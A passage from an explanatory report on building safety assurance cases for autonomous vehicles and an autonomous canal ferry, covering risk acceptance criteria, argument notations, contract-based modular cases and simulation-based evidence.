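The main objection to constraints is that they can lead to more deaths, for example if a rule keeps a vehicle off the road that would have halved total deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce net safety. They argue that society already accepts this for human drivers, who are not allowed to run stop signs even where a study finds that doing so prevents rear-end collisions. Deciding who may impose a constraint is a harder problem. Under their definition, constraints come from "stakeholder requirements", and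 if every stakeholder could add one, any group could veto any system.

DNV's researchers have adopted the idea for complex systems in general. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) expresses constraints as contracts. A robotaxi has to guarantee the safety of its passengers and nearby road users, and respect limits set by the city, such as keeping out of emergency lanes. The ferry would need similar constraints. It stops when a boat crosses its path, which is sensible unless the stopped ferry blocks a rescue boat.

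### Benefit, harm, autonomy and fairness in one case

When constraints conflict, somebody has to justify the compromise. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a University of York template for doing so. It starts from four principles of medical ethics. The developer has to argue that the system benefits people, causes no unjustified harm, respects people's control over their own lives, and distributes all of this fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others.

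The team's example is an imagined robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile area. For each group affected, from passengers and pedestrians to the operator and the city council, the team records the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy. These records are the basis for the claim about fairness, which is above the other three in the argument.

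The test for the whole case is whether affected people "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy. Only objections with a good reason behind them count, so not everyone has a veto. A pedestrian who faces more danger so that others can travel more cheaply does seem to have a good reason to object.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this template to ordinary safety engineering. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Arguments about the individual AI models support a safety argument for the whole system, which in turn supports the ethical argument at the top. A claim that pedestrians bear no unfair risk could then be traced down to how reliably the cameras detect someone crossing at night. Two of the fairness claims are especially demanding: that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit, and that the system does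 not entrench existing inequalities.

The template is better at exposing a compromise than at settling it. It doesn't specify how much extra danger a shorter journey would justify, and a developer who writes the case alone may judge every objection unreasonable. Porter and colleagues want affected people to take part, which helps but again raises the problem of who chooses them. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

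### Why value needs its own evidence

Many projects start because of an expected benefit that nobody examines again. An assurance case can treat that benefit like any other claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, does this in its top-level claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. A harmless system that achieves nothing would not satisfy that claim.

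The developer might claim that the ferry shortens the average commute across the canal by ten minutes for at least 500 people a day (invented figures). The developer could support this claim before launch with travel surveys and timed crossings, and check it afterwards with passenger counts. The claim has to compare the ferry with how people would otherwise have travelled. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than human-driven cars. A robotaxi that is only as safe as a human driver would then make travel more dangerous, and the lost fares could also weaken bus and train services.

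A proven benefit can justify accepting more risk, but the evidence must still show that the risk is within the higher limit. Suppose a city would accept one serious injury per million crossings from a ferry that duplicates a bridge, and three from a ferry that saves every passenger an hour. If the developer's evidence shows only that the rate is between 0.1 and 10 per million, it doesn't show that the ferry meets either limit.

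### An invented fleet that saves four lives

Suppose taxi trips in a city cause 10 deaths a year with human drivers, 2 of them pedestrians. A driverless fleet takes over all the trips, and yearly deaths fall to 6, 3 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 8 to 3. The figures are invented, but assume for now that they are reliable long-run averages.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
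|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Unknown | It depends on which precautions remain. If driving more slowly near crossings would save a pedestrian a year at little cost, the fleet fails until it does so. |
| At least as safe as the existing system | Passes | Total deaths fall by 40%, if human-driven taxis are the existing system. |
| Fewer harms than human operation | Passes | 6 is less than 10. |
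| Absence of unreasonable risk | A matter of judgement | Under Waymo's criteria, the review of vulnerable road users should catch the problem, but no single criterion decides the outcome. |
| British Act: better road safety overall | Passes | Fewer people die than would have otherwise. |
| British Act: careful and competent driver | Unknown | The 10 deaths include those caused by drunk and distracted drivers. |
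| British draft: no disproportionate increase for any group | Probably fails | Pedestrian deaths rise by half while everyone else becomes safer. |
| Koopman and Widen's constraints | Fails if one of them protects pedestrians | A lower total can't make up for a broken constraint. |
| York's fairness claim | Fails unless the developer can justify the trade-off | Pedestrians can object that they pay for other people's safety. |

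Small changes to the example alter several of the results. If half the passengers would otherwise have taken a very safe bus, the old system would have caused only about 5 deaths, and the fleet would be more dangerous than what it replaced, though still safer than human drivers on the same trips. If drink, speeding or distraction caused 6 of the original 10 deaths, careful drivers might have caused only 4, and the fleet would fall short of the British standard.

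Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who the pedestrians are. If everyone in the city walks and rides about equally, each resident's total risk falls, and few would have reason to object. If the pedestrians are mostly children or people who can't afford taxis, they bear the extra risk and get nothing in return, which Habli and colleagues rule out.

In practice, nobody would know the long-run averages. If the true figure were still 10 deaths a year, chance alone would produce a year with 6 or fewer about 13% of the time. Five years of data would make the overall gain fairly clear, since the chance of 30 or fewer deaths where 50 were expected is below 1%. The rise in pedestrian deaths would be less certain, because 15 or more deaths where 10 were expected would happen by chance about 8% of the time. A regulator that relied on counting deaths could therefore confirm the benefit well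 before it could confirm the harm. Near misses and simulated encounters with pedestrians would give an earlier warning.

### Whether delay costs lives

With the same figures, each year without the fleet means four more deaths. Suppose the developer waits two years for a better version that would cause 5 deaths a year instead of 6. The delay leads to eight more deaths, and the better version then prevents one more death each year, so it takes eight years to make up the difference. If the developer can install the better version in cars already on the road, waiting never makes up the difference. Supporters of early deployment add that fleets improve with experience, and they can cite Waymo's crash record as evidence that driverless cars can already be safer than the average driver.

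The Department for Transport uses a version of this argument. It expects that setting a standard higher than the careful and competent driver would delay deployment and the resulting improvement in road safety, though it does not estimate how many lives are at stake. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence agreed. Others thought the careful and competent driver standard was unambitious given what the vehicles could do, and that it might reduce public acceptance.

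The calculation assumes that the developer knows the fleet will cause 6 deaths, but before deployment the developer has only a prediction. If the true figure were as likely to be 14 as 6, the expected saving would be zero. Early deployment can also cause delays. Habli and colleagues note that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, suspended its robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries. Even if the predicted total is correct, pedestrians can still object that they never agreed to the exchange.

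The argument from delay is also weakest for pilots, where developers are most tempted to use it. A pilot with a hundredth of the cars would save one life in 25 years, so postponing it by a few months would lead to almost no additional deaths. A pilot mainly provides information. Postponing a full fleet would lead to far more deaths, but by then the developer should have the evidence from the pilot. Expanding in stages, as Waymo does with its mileage caps, therefore addresses much of the concern about delay without accepting weak evidence. Kapusta and colleagues also want faster deployment, and they expect it to come mainly from clear and consistent requirements, so that developers know in advance what they have to show.

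Good evidence of a large safety improvement makes the argument for deployment strong. Holding back the invented fleet until it caused no deaths would be very hard to defend to the people it could have saved, though asking the developer to slow the cars down near crossings first would be much easier to justify. Delay matters less for the ferry in Trondheim, because people who can't take it go round the canal, and another year of testing mostly means longer journeys for them.

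## Building the argument and dividing it among the parties

Once the parties know what the ferry has to achieve and how much risk they will accept, somebody has to connect the claims to evidence. The three-line case about the ferry's distance from other boats can be written as plain text, but larger cases need a notation.

### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the 1990s, and its users agreed on a common standard in 2011. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British group, published the third version, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. The reasoning is a "strategy", in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution", in a circle. Other shapes hold the context, justifications and assumptions. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagramming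 software, defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so assumptions are a reasonable place for a reviewer to start.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, has only three main elements, the ones in its name. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the argument is optional where the approach is straightforward or familiar to the audience. GSN also allows one goal to connect directly to another. Both shortcuts save space but omit the argument, which is what distinguishes an assurance case. If the log of 400 trial crossings sat directly under the claim about distance, the case would have no argument box in which to raise questions about kayaks.

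The notations differ more in how they handle large cases. GSN has an extension for modules, which are parts of an argument with defined interfaces. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) found nothing comparable in CAE and added modules of its own. Researchers at York and DNV use GSN.

Neither notation makes a weak argument stronger. In his 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave criticised consultants for drawing GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that putting "acceptably safe" at the top can lead people to assume what they are supposed to show.

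### The five steps of Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) allows only five kinds of argument step, to make gaps harder to hide. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) reports that the five came from an analysis of real safety cases. Each step usually needs a side claim that justifies the step. The ferry examples below are invented.

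| Step | What it does | Ferry example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence incorporation | Turns a piece of evidence into a claim | The trial log supports "in 400 trial crossings, the ferry never came within 20 metres of another boat" | The log is complete and its distances are accurate |
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | "The ferry stays at least 20 metres from every obstacle" supports "the ferry keeps a safe distance" | 20 metres is safe at the ferry's speed |
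| Substitution | Transfers a claim from one thing to an equivalent one | "The test ferry stops within 8 metres" supports "the ferry in service stops within 8 metres" | Both have the same hull, thrusters and software, and carry similar loads |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Separate claims about boats, swimmers and fixed objects support a claim about all obstacles | The list is complete, and the ferry can keep clear of all of them at once |
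| Calculation | Computes or proves a value | A planned distance of 25 metres, less errors of 3 and 2 metres, supports "at least 20 metres" | There are no other sources of error |

The second half of the side claim for decomposition, which concerns how the parts interact, is easy to forget. Separate trials could show that the ferry keeps clear of a kayak and of a motorboat. But when both are present, slowing down for a kayak ahead might leave the ferry in the path of a motorboat coming from the side.

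Bloomfield and Rushby want argument steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are true. In an inductive step, those claims only make it more likely. Their standard is stricter than common practice. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety case arguments as usually inductive.

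Even with deductive steps, the case rests on evidence that is only plausible, so it isn't a proof. But the steps require engineers to state doubtful assumptions explicitly. An engineer who isn't sure that the list of obstacles is complete has to write "the list is complete" as a side claim and find evidence for it, so a reviewer can see how thin that evidence is. Early in a project, when a step is bound to have gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder side claim that something is missing, which stays in the diagram without support until somebody deals with it.

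Bloomfield and Rushby show the benefit with a test report that an analyst first uses to support a reliability claim in a single step. They split this step into evidence incorporation, which yields "passed N tests", and substitution, which uses a statistical model to infer reliability from that result. The split exposes a weakness, because even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The claim therefore has to become N successes in a row and no other failures. Similarly, 400 clean crossings would mean little if the ferry team had left out 30 others in which a safety operator took over.

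The steps also work outside transport. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies them to a case about misusing AI models for cyberattacks and describes substitution as turning "something measured" into "something useful".

### Why DNV gave up on a single case

After analysing the stakeholders and the operational risks, DNV's team tried to write a single case for the ferry's safe navigation. They used a commercial tool to build the argument and to trace confidence from the evidence up to the top claims. McGeorge and Glomsrud report that the single case was impracticable because the argument needed too many nodes (the boxes in the diagram), with too many complex dependencies between them. Several parties also shared the responsibilities and did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to one another.

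This is one team's experience, reported without the number of nodes in the argument or the hours spent on it, so it doesn't show that a single case can never work. A company that builds most of its own system would have less trouble with disclosure. But the ferry was a fairly easy subject, since it adjusts its speed along a fixed path across a canal. If a single argument was too difficult for the ferry, it is unlikely to be easier for a robotaxi with many suppliers.

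Some of the bulk in such cases is avoidable. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, observe that engineers clutter arguments with work processes, project plans and descriptions of the system, all written out as claims. They offer four rules of thumb:

1. Use arguments only for argumentation, and keep plans and system models in their own documents.
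2. Build the argument around established theories and methods, which it can cite without repeating.
3. Put complexity into modules that people can assure separately.
4. Make the structure of the case follow the structure of the system.

The last rule covers how to divide the case. DNV's researchers start from the components and the parties responsible for them, rather than writing a whole case first and then splitting it wherever is convenient. In their experience, this makes cases simpler and their modules easier to reuse, though they have not published a comparison.

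### Contracts and refinements

The remedy is a contract, a concept from computer science. A contract K = (A, G) pairs a set of assumptions A with a guarantee G. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. If an assumption is false, the contract requires nothing, so the component can satisfy it even when G fails.

A refinement links two contracts. It is valid if one party's guarantee implies another party's assumption. For example, a guarantee that the sensors locate boats to within 3 metres is enough for a planner that assumes an accuracy of 5 metres, but not for one that assumes 1 metre. An assumption about the whole ferry, such as a limit on the wind, can also be passed down to a component that depends on it.

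The argument for the whole ferry has three claims: the surroundings are as assumed, each component satisfies its contract, and each refinement is valid. If all three are true and the contracts are complete, the ferry's guarantee follows.

DNV's researchers turn each contract and each refinement into a module of the case. McGeorge and Glomsrud's example has one system, three components and four links, so it needs four contract modules and four refinement modules. In a contract module, experts argue from the assumptions to the guarantee, using whatever evidence suits their field. In a refinement module, they argue from one party's guarantee to the other's assumption. Only the people who design the overall structure need to know the theory of contracts. A thruster specialist just has to show that the thrusters meet the contract's guarantee when its assumptions hold.

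The team can also look for risks one module at a time. For a contract, McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions hold. For a refinement, they ask whether the guarantee could hold while the assumption that depends on it is false. The team can start with whatever worries it most. On the ferry this was autonomous navigation, so the team could treat the positioning system, which is complex but has a good track record, as a single block.

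This arrangement protects only some of a supplier's secrets. A camera supplier can withhold its software and training data from the planner's supplier, but it has to disclose how accurate the cameras are and the conditions in which they perform badly, because the planner's supplier needs that information. Some companies may consider their product's weaknesses more sensitive than its design. Someone also has to inspect the inside of the module or trust the supplier's claims about it.

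In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) propose a similar arrangement for factory machinery, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. They point out that these cases rest on some assumptions that no component can meet. An infrared camera, for instance, detects workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear. Such assumptions become limits on where and how customers may use the system.

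### Reusing modules

If a supplier updates a component without changing its contract, the other parties' modules can stay as they are. To preserve this advantage, DNV's researchers changed an earlier method by Nešić and colleagues, which let a component's guarantee support the system's guarantee directly. They inserted an assumption between the two guarantees. If the team replaces the component with one that has a different guarantee, it can then revise the refinement without changing the argument for the system.

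Reuse saves the most work for a family of similar products. Suppose a shipyard offers five sensing systems, five planners and five positioning systems. That makes 125 possible ferries but only 15 component modules. The yard also needs 25 compatibility checks between sensing and planning and another 25 between planning and positioning. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments by AI agents, similarly concludes that reuse reduces repeated verification, but compatibility checks still depend on the combination. The 50 pairwise checks could still miss a problem that occurs only when three particular products are on the same boat.

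### The published ferry contracts

Glomsrud and colleagues published the following contracts for avoiding collisions during a crossing:

| Party | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ferry | Assumptions about the surroundings, still to be worked out | Keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Provides the position, movement and size of obstacles, and the ferry's own position and movement, to an agreed accuracy |
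| Motion planning | Its settings contain a valid route and a safe minimum distance; it receives the data above; the positioning system moves the ferry as instructed, to an agreed accuracy | Takes over responsibility for the ferry's guarantee; provides the next target to keep the ferry safe, allowing for errors in sensing and positioning |
| Positioning | It receives a target | Moves the ferry to the target, to an agreed accuracy |
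| Deploying company | None listed | The settings contain a valid route and a safe minimum distance |

The planner is at the centre because it makes the decisions. Glomsrud and colleagues compare it to a leader who answers for an organisation without doing all the work. They derived its assumptions by asking how it could cause a collision, for example by sending no target or by ordering the wrong speed, position or heading. When a cause lay in another component, its absence became an assumption for the planner and a guarantee that another party had to give.

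Situational awareness covers the sensors and the software that interprets their data. Its only assumption is about the canal, so no supplier can guarantee it. If people start using a new kind of low, fast board that the designers never considered, the sensing system may fail to detect the board without breaking its contract.

The planner needs the positioning system to carry out its instructions, and the positioning system needs the planner to supply them, so neither guarantee can be established first. Engineers usually solve this problem by arguing one step at a time. If both systems have worked so far, the planner can send a good target now, and the positioning system can then follow it. The argument also has to cover how the crossing starts and what happens when a message is lost.

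Everything the parties decided about acceptable risk ends up in one setting in the deploying company's contract. If the company sets the minimum distance too small, the ferry will pass too close to kayakers even if all the equipment works perfectly.

The published contracts leave the "agreed accuracy" without a number. In a real project, much of the negotiation would be about those numbers.

### An invented crossing in a strong current

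Suppose, using invented figures, that the ferry must stay at least 20 metres from every obstacle, and the planner aims for 25. The situational awareness system locates obstacles to within 3 metres, and the positioning system keeps the ferry within 2 metres of its target. If both errors are as large as possible and both bring the ferry closer to the obstacle, it is still 25 − 3 − 2 = 20 metres away.

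After days of rain, a strong current runs through the canal and the positioning error grows to 6 metres, so the assured distance falls to 25 − 3 − 6 = 16 metres. The ferry may well be further away, since the errors can cancel out, but nobody can promise more than 16 metres.

The planner met its contract, because the targets it sent would have been safe if all its assumptions had been true. One assumption was false. The supplier of the positioning system may have met its contract too, if it guaranteed an accuracy of 2 metres only in weak currents. The refinement failed because "within 2 metres in weak currents" does not ensure "within 2 metres". Testing each product against its own contract would not have revealed this, but a reviewer could have found it by comparing the two lines.

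If the supplier had instead promised 2 metres in any current, the refinement would have been valid and the supplier would have broken its contract. So who is at fault, the supplier or whoever put the parts together, depends on the wording of one guarantee.

McGeorge and Glomsrud describe two ways to close such a gap: improve the component, or relax the assumption that depends on it. Here, the supplier could fit stronger thrusters, or the planner could aim for 29 metres, since 29 − 3 − 6 = 20, but the ferry would then stop more often. The operating company could also suspend the service in strong currents. Someone would then have to measure the current and have the authority to stop the ferry, which adds new assumptions. Each solution puts the burden on a different party, and McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the parties to negotiate.

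### What SACE and UL 4600 offer

Contracts help divide a case, but they don't tell a developer what the case should cover. Two widely known documents do, in different ways.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out an eight-stage process in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. In the first three stages, the developer defines where the system will operate, identifies situations there that could be hazardous, and specifies how to operate safely in them. The next three cover safety requirements, the design, and failures that the design itself could introduce. The seventh covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was made for, and the eighth covers verification. The developer fills in a GSN template at each stage, building the assurance case alongside the system.

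The middle stages repeat at every level of detail, from the whole system down to its subsystems. At each level, the developer has to show that the new requirements capture the intent of the ones above and look for new dangers, because a design can meet every requirement and still do something hazardous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle whose cameras work poorly in low, bright sun, so that it could drive too close to the footpath. Nobody could have foreseen this danger from the requirements alone, before choosing the cameras.

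SACE covers only work before deployment, and only a single system rather than several autonomous systems working together. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. Separate guidance covers components that use machine learning.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, prescribes the topics that a finished safety case must address, according to UL. It does not define a process, and according to the scope text published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), even the order of its sections implies no order of work. For example, a developer may use any reasonable method to list the hazards but must keep a log of them. In *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, from the trade magazine Mobility Engineering, Koopman, the standard's main author, says that companies do not have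 the same freedom in how they describe a vehicle's safety.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan paraphrase as "Have you considered this?" The prompts cover more than the vehicle's design, including software tools, maintenance, updates and performance indicators that show whether claims still hold in service. The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* also lists off-the-shelf and legacy components. The standard's scope, reproduced in the catalogue GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. A company could therefore answer every prompt and still miss an important hazard.

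UL 4600 also leaves the company to construct the argument, and templates now exist to help with this. Wagner and Carlan's template has three main branches: the organisation is trustworthy, the vehicle is safe by design, and the company deals with hazards that emerge in operation. They have published its first nine levels.

SACE suits a developer starting a new project with no established way of handling autonomy, because it provides an order of work and an argument to fill in. It also fits the ferry more easily than UL 4600 does, since it covers autonomous systems of any kind. UL 4600 suits a company that already has its own process, or an assessor checking a case for omissions. Its third edition, ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is about vehicles and refers to the task of driving, so a ferry developer would have to adapt it. Neither document replaces contracts when several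 suppliers share the work. The ferry team could reasonably follow SACE as it works, divide the case by contract, and go through UL 4600's prompts before submitting the case.

People may fill in the blanks of any template without thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish templates that work like a legal form for a will, where somebody has already done the thinking, from templates that serve as scaffolding. They recommend the second kind for autonomous systems and support their own templates with long discussions of what could be wrong.

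### Whether dividing the case loses risks

McGeorge and Glomsrud maintain that their method keeps track of dependencies and accounts for emergent behaviour, which arises only when components interact. The logic supports a narrower conclusion, because contracts keep track only of the risks that somebody has written into them, and a system can fail in other ways.

One way is through a missing assumption. The published ferry contracts specify how accurate the data must be, but not how old they can be. If the ferry moves at 1.5 metres per second towards a boat approaching at 3 metres per second, and the data arrive two seconds late, the gap has already shrunk by 9 metres. Unless the software predicts the boat's movement well, the 20 metres in the earlier example become 11, even though every position was accurate when the sensors measured it.

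Components can also fail together. Suppose the sensing error exceeds its limit on one crossing in 1,000, the positioning error does the same, and a collision requires both. If the errors are unrelated, they coincide on one crossing in a million. If the same storms cause both, they could coincide on one in 1,000. The evidence in the two component modules would be the same in both cases. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore want engineers to combine such uncertainties in a model of the whole system rather than in the argument. That is sensible, but somebody still has to build and check a model that covers every supplier's components. Hawkins and colleagues also expect developers to look for common causes of failure throughout the process.

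DNV's method assigns failures between modules to an owner. Each refinement belongs to the system that contains the linked components, so the party responsible for the whole ferry is also responsible for the gap in the current example. This is slightly less clear in the published contracts, because the planner takes over the ferry's own guarantee, and the planner's supplier could be blamed for a mismatch it had no way to see. The simplest protection is to write the responsible party's name next to every refinement. The assurance case in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* similarly shows responsibilities alongside assumptions, although its roles are only illustrative.

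It is less clear who checks that the assumptions are complete. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave this to experts in each field, and refer to the work on the ferry for a method. But in that work, Glomsrud and colleagues concentrated on the planner and left further assumptions and guarantees for later rounds. They also omitted the steps for assuring dependencies, for lack of space. The part of the method that should catch failures between modules therefore has the least published evidence. McGeorge and Glomsrud added in a 2025 footnote that assuring the completeness of a system's assumptions takes strong knowledge of the technology, which comes only from fully assuring the system. This means a supplier can't be certain that its contract is complete when it signs.

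Better tools help with only part of this. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a tool that writes contracts for software libraries and proves that the code satisfies them, but people still have to review whether the contracts match the requirements, for instance whether an assumption is too strong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that large AI models could identify missing assumptions, but anything they generate needs checking against the requirements and the system's observed behaviour. Adler and Klaes would have the developer argue separately that the assumptions are complete, which at least gives an auditor an argument to challenge.

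The ferry team could add two safeguards at modest cost. It could ask people who have not seen the contracts to analyse the hazards of the whole ferry, then check whether each hazard violates a contract or refinement. A hazard that violates none of them would suggest that something is missing. The team could also test the assembled ferry in simulation and on the water, including in conditions just outside the listed assumptions, such as a current slightly stronger than the limit.

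Neither safeguard establishes who is responsible for problems above the level of the ferry, such as when the ferry blocks a rescue boat or a wheelchair user can't cross another party's quay. DNV's scheme assigns refinements at that level to the city's transport system. No company sells that system as a product, so nobody has to write those modules unless the municipality accepts the role.

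## Gathering evidence from analysis, simulation and operation

The ferry's contracts list what each part has to guarantee, and each guarantee needs supporting evidence. The team gathers this evidence in Stage 2 of DNV's framework, assuring one component, or one link between components, at a time.

In the process Glomsrud and colleagues describe, the team picks a component and one of its responsibilities, such as the planner's duty to keep the ferry clear of other boats. It establishes whether the component will be used in a known place, because a supplier that sells one planner to many shipyards has to guess what waters it will work in. The team then checks that the contract makes sense, decides which kinds of evidence to seek, gathers the evidence, and assesses how strong and relevant it is and how much of the contract it covers. If the component falls short, the team improves it, relaxes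 its contract or changes how the parts fit together, and repeats the steps.

### Observations, insights and circumstantial evidence

The framework uses three kinds of evidence. Observations are records of what the component did in trials, simulations or service. Insights come from examining how it works inside. Circumstantial evidence concerns the people who made it, including what they know and whether they are capable of building it.

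Observations are the most direct evidence, and a reviewer can use them without understanding the software. But they cover only the conditions that occurred, so a reviewer can learn little from a clean record in September about how the system will handle ice in January.

Insights can extend a conclusion to cases that nobody tested. For example, an earlier version of milliAmpere 2's software updated its information about other boats only every four seconds. An engineer who knows this can predict trouble with sharply turning boats before running any tests. But the engineer may understand the design correctly while the finished product differs from it. Insights are also hard to obtain for learned components, since nobody can inspect a vision system and find its rule for recognising a kayak.

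Circumstantial evidence mainly affects how far a reviewer should believe the other evidence. For example, a test log deserves more weight if it comes from a team known to record its failed runs. Circumstantial evidence can't show that the ferry keeps its distance, because careful companies also make mistakes. But early in a project, before there is anything to test, it may be the only evidence available.

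Glomsrud and colleagues planned to use observations and insights for the ferry as a whole. They thought trials of the real ferry would not provide enough evidence, and that suppliers also needed to know how the parts worked to fit them together. For the planner, they concentrated on simulation. They did not use circumstantial evidence in the published example.

British regulators also want a mixture of evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, aviation and shipping. The participants discussed inspection robots and asked for simulations, physical tests and real-world trials, with trials in restricted areas before wider use. They also wanted explicit assumptions, evidence about fallback modes,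 and proof that human operators can step in when needed.

### From hazards to simulated encounters

The planner's contract came from a list of ways the planner could cause a collision. Glomsrud and colleagues propose also using the contract to design the simulation. The contract's assumptions determine which conditions to vary, including the route and the behaviour of other boats, and its guarantee determines what to measure, mainly the distance to the nearest obstacle. The assumptions about sensing and positioning also determine how accurately those systems must be simulated.

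Suppose the contract assumes that the sensors locate boats to within 3 metres. The simulator should then give the planner positions with errors of up to 3 metres. If the planner fails only when the errors reach 10 metres, it has not violated its contract, although the ferry's operator would want to know about the failure. An automated method would choose the test cases, some to explore untried conditions and others to focus on conditions in which the ferry had performed badly.

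Glomsrud and colleagues report no simulation results and present the test scope, pass criteria and simulator accuracy as open research questions. Their paper therefore provides a plan for gathering evidence, but does not support its claim that the planner meets its contract or its claims about sensing and positioning. According to the Research Council of Norway, a follow-up project called SIMPLEX uses the same ferry and focuses on how to develop and validate simulators.

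### Searching for collisions with milliAmpere 2

*Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* reports simulation tests of an earlier version of the ferry's collision avoidance software. A different team, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel (2024), ran the tests while working at NTNU and Zeabuz.

The researchers tested the ferry with adaptive stress testing, a method first developed for aircraft. A learning program steers the other boats and is trained to make the ferry crash. It receives a large reward for a collision. If a run ends without one, it loses more points the farther the boats were from the ferry. It also loses points throughout each run for unlikely behaviour. Over thousands of runs, it should learn the most likely ways for the ferry to fail.

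The program could vary each boat's speed and heading, and the error in the positions the ferry received. The researchers set up encounters with one fast boat, one slow boat or two fast boats. The ferry followed a straight path at up to 1.2 metres per second and could avoid the boats only by changing its speed.

A run counted as a failure if the ferry entered a diamond-shaped zone around another boat. The zone extended 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the boat's position to allow for the size of both vessels and a safety margin, so some failures would have been near misses rather than collisions. The ferry failed in 4,493 of 50,000 simulations (9.0%) with a version of the program that had access to the simulator's internal state, and in 4,035 of 50,000 (8.1%) with a version that did not.

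These percentages do not predict collision rates in Trondheim, because the program was designed to search for dangerous situations. The individual failures are more informative. In one, a boat travelling west at about 4.6 metres per second turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before they collided. In another, the ferry was caught between two boats and tried to pass behind one of them, which then turned and blocked its way. The ferry had last updated its information about the boats 3.6 seconds before the collision. The published ferry contracts omit this danger of relying on old data.

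The search found more than 8,000 failures, yet Vatle and colleagues conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour. That conclusion is hard to accept unless almost all of the failures required other boats to behave absurdly. The researchers describe much of the boats' behaviour as irrational and its realism as debatable, but they were still studying the failures in detail when they published. The results would support a stronger claim if the team had corrected the software, repeated the search and found that only absurd cases remained.

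The definition of failure also affected the results. At first, most of the collisions involved boats ramming the ferry while it stood still. The researchers decided that these were not really failures of collision avoidance, so they then counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. This makes sense for deliberate attacks, but it also excludes cases in which the ferry stopped in a boat's path when it should have kept going, a mistake that a planner limited to changing speed could well make. The search would also not report a problem if the ferry waited forever behind an obstacle.

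The study didn't test several claims about the ferry. The simulated water had no wind or current, so the results don't show whether the ferry can hold its position after days of rain. The simulator also gave the planner the boats' true positions with random errors added, so the results provide no evidence that real cameras would notice a kayak.

### What a human tester adds

Nobody can examine 100,000 simulation runs by hand, so software has to assess most of them. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes how human testers work with such software. One program generates traffic situations, a simulator runs them, and another program judges the results and directs the search towards situations that the ship handled badly. Testers set up the process, check a sample of the verdicts and investigate odd results.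 They also design their own cases, based on past accidents and on weaknesses they have already noticed.

Automatic marking is difficult because the international rules for preventing collisions at sea are deliberately flexible. They require "good seamanship" and action in "ample time", terms that researchers have only partly converted into formulas. Vatle and colleagues note that the ferry's planner does not fully follow the rules, which rely more on changes of course than of speed. A program that applied the rules literally might mark the ferry down for slowing to let a boat pass in a narrow canal, even though an experienced navigator could consider this sensible.

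Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers learn a system's limits by working with it closely, and can then judge how far to trust it. As navigation systems take over the navigator's work, testers "inherit" some of the navigator's responsibility and need better tools and methods to fulfil it. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a company whose business is testing ships, and the paper is a discussion that reports no experiment. It doesn't show that testers trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, and a tester who has watched thousands of clean runs may trust a system simply out of habit.

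DNV could find out by planting faults in a planner and measuring whether the testers' confidence falls. The planted faults would also show whether the automatic search works. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which researchers search for collisions involving a ship with simplified software that they know cannot consider all nearby ships at once.

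### What makes a simulation credible

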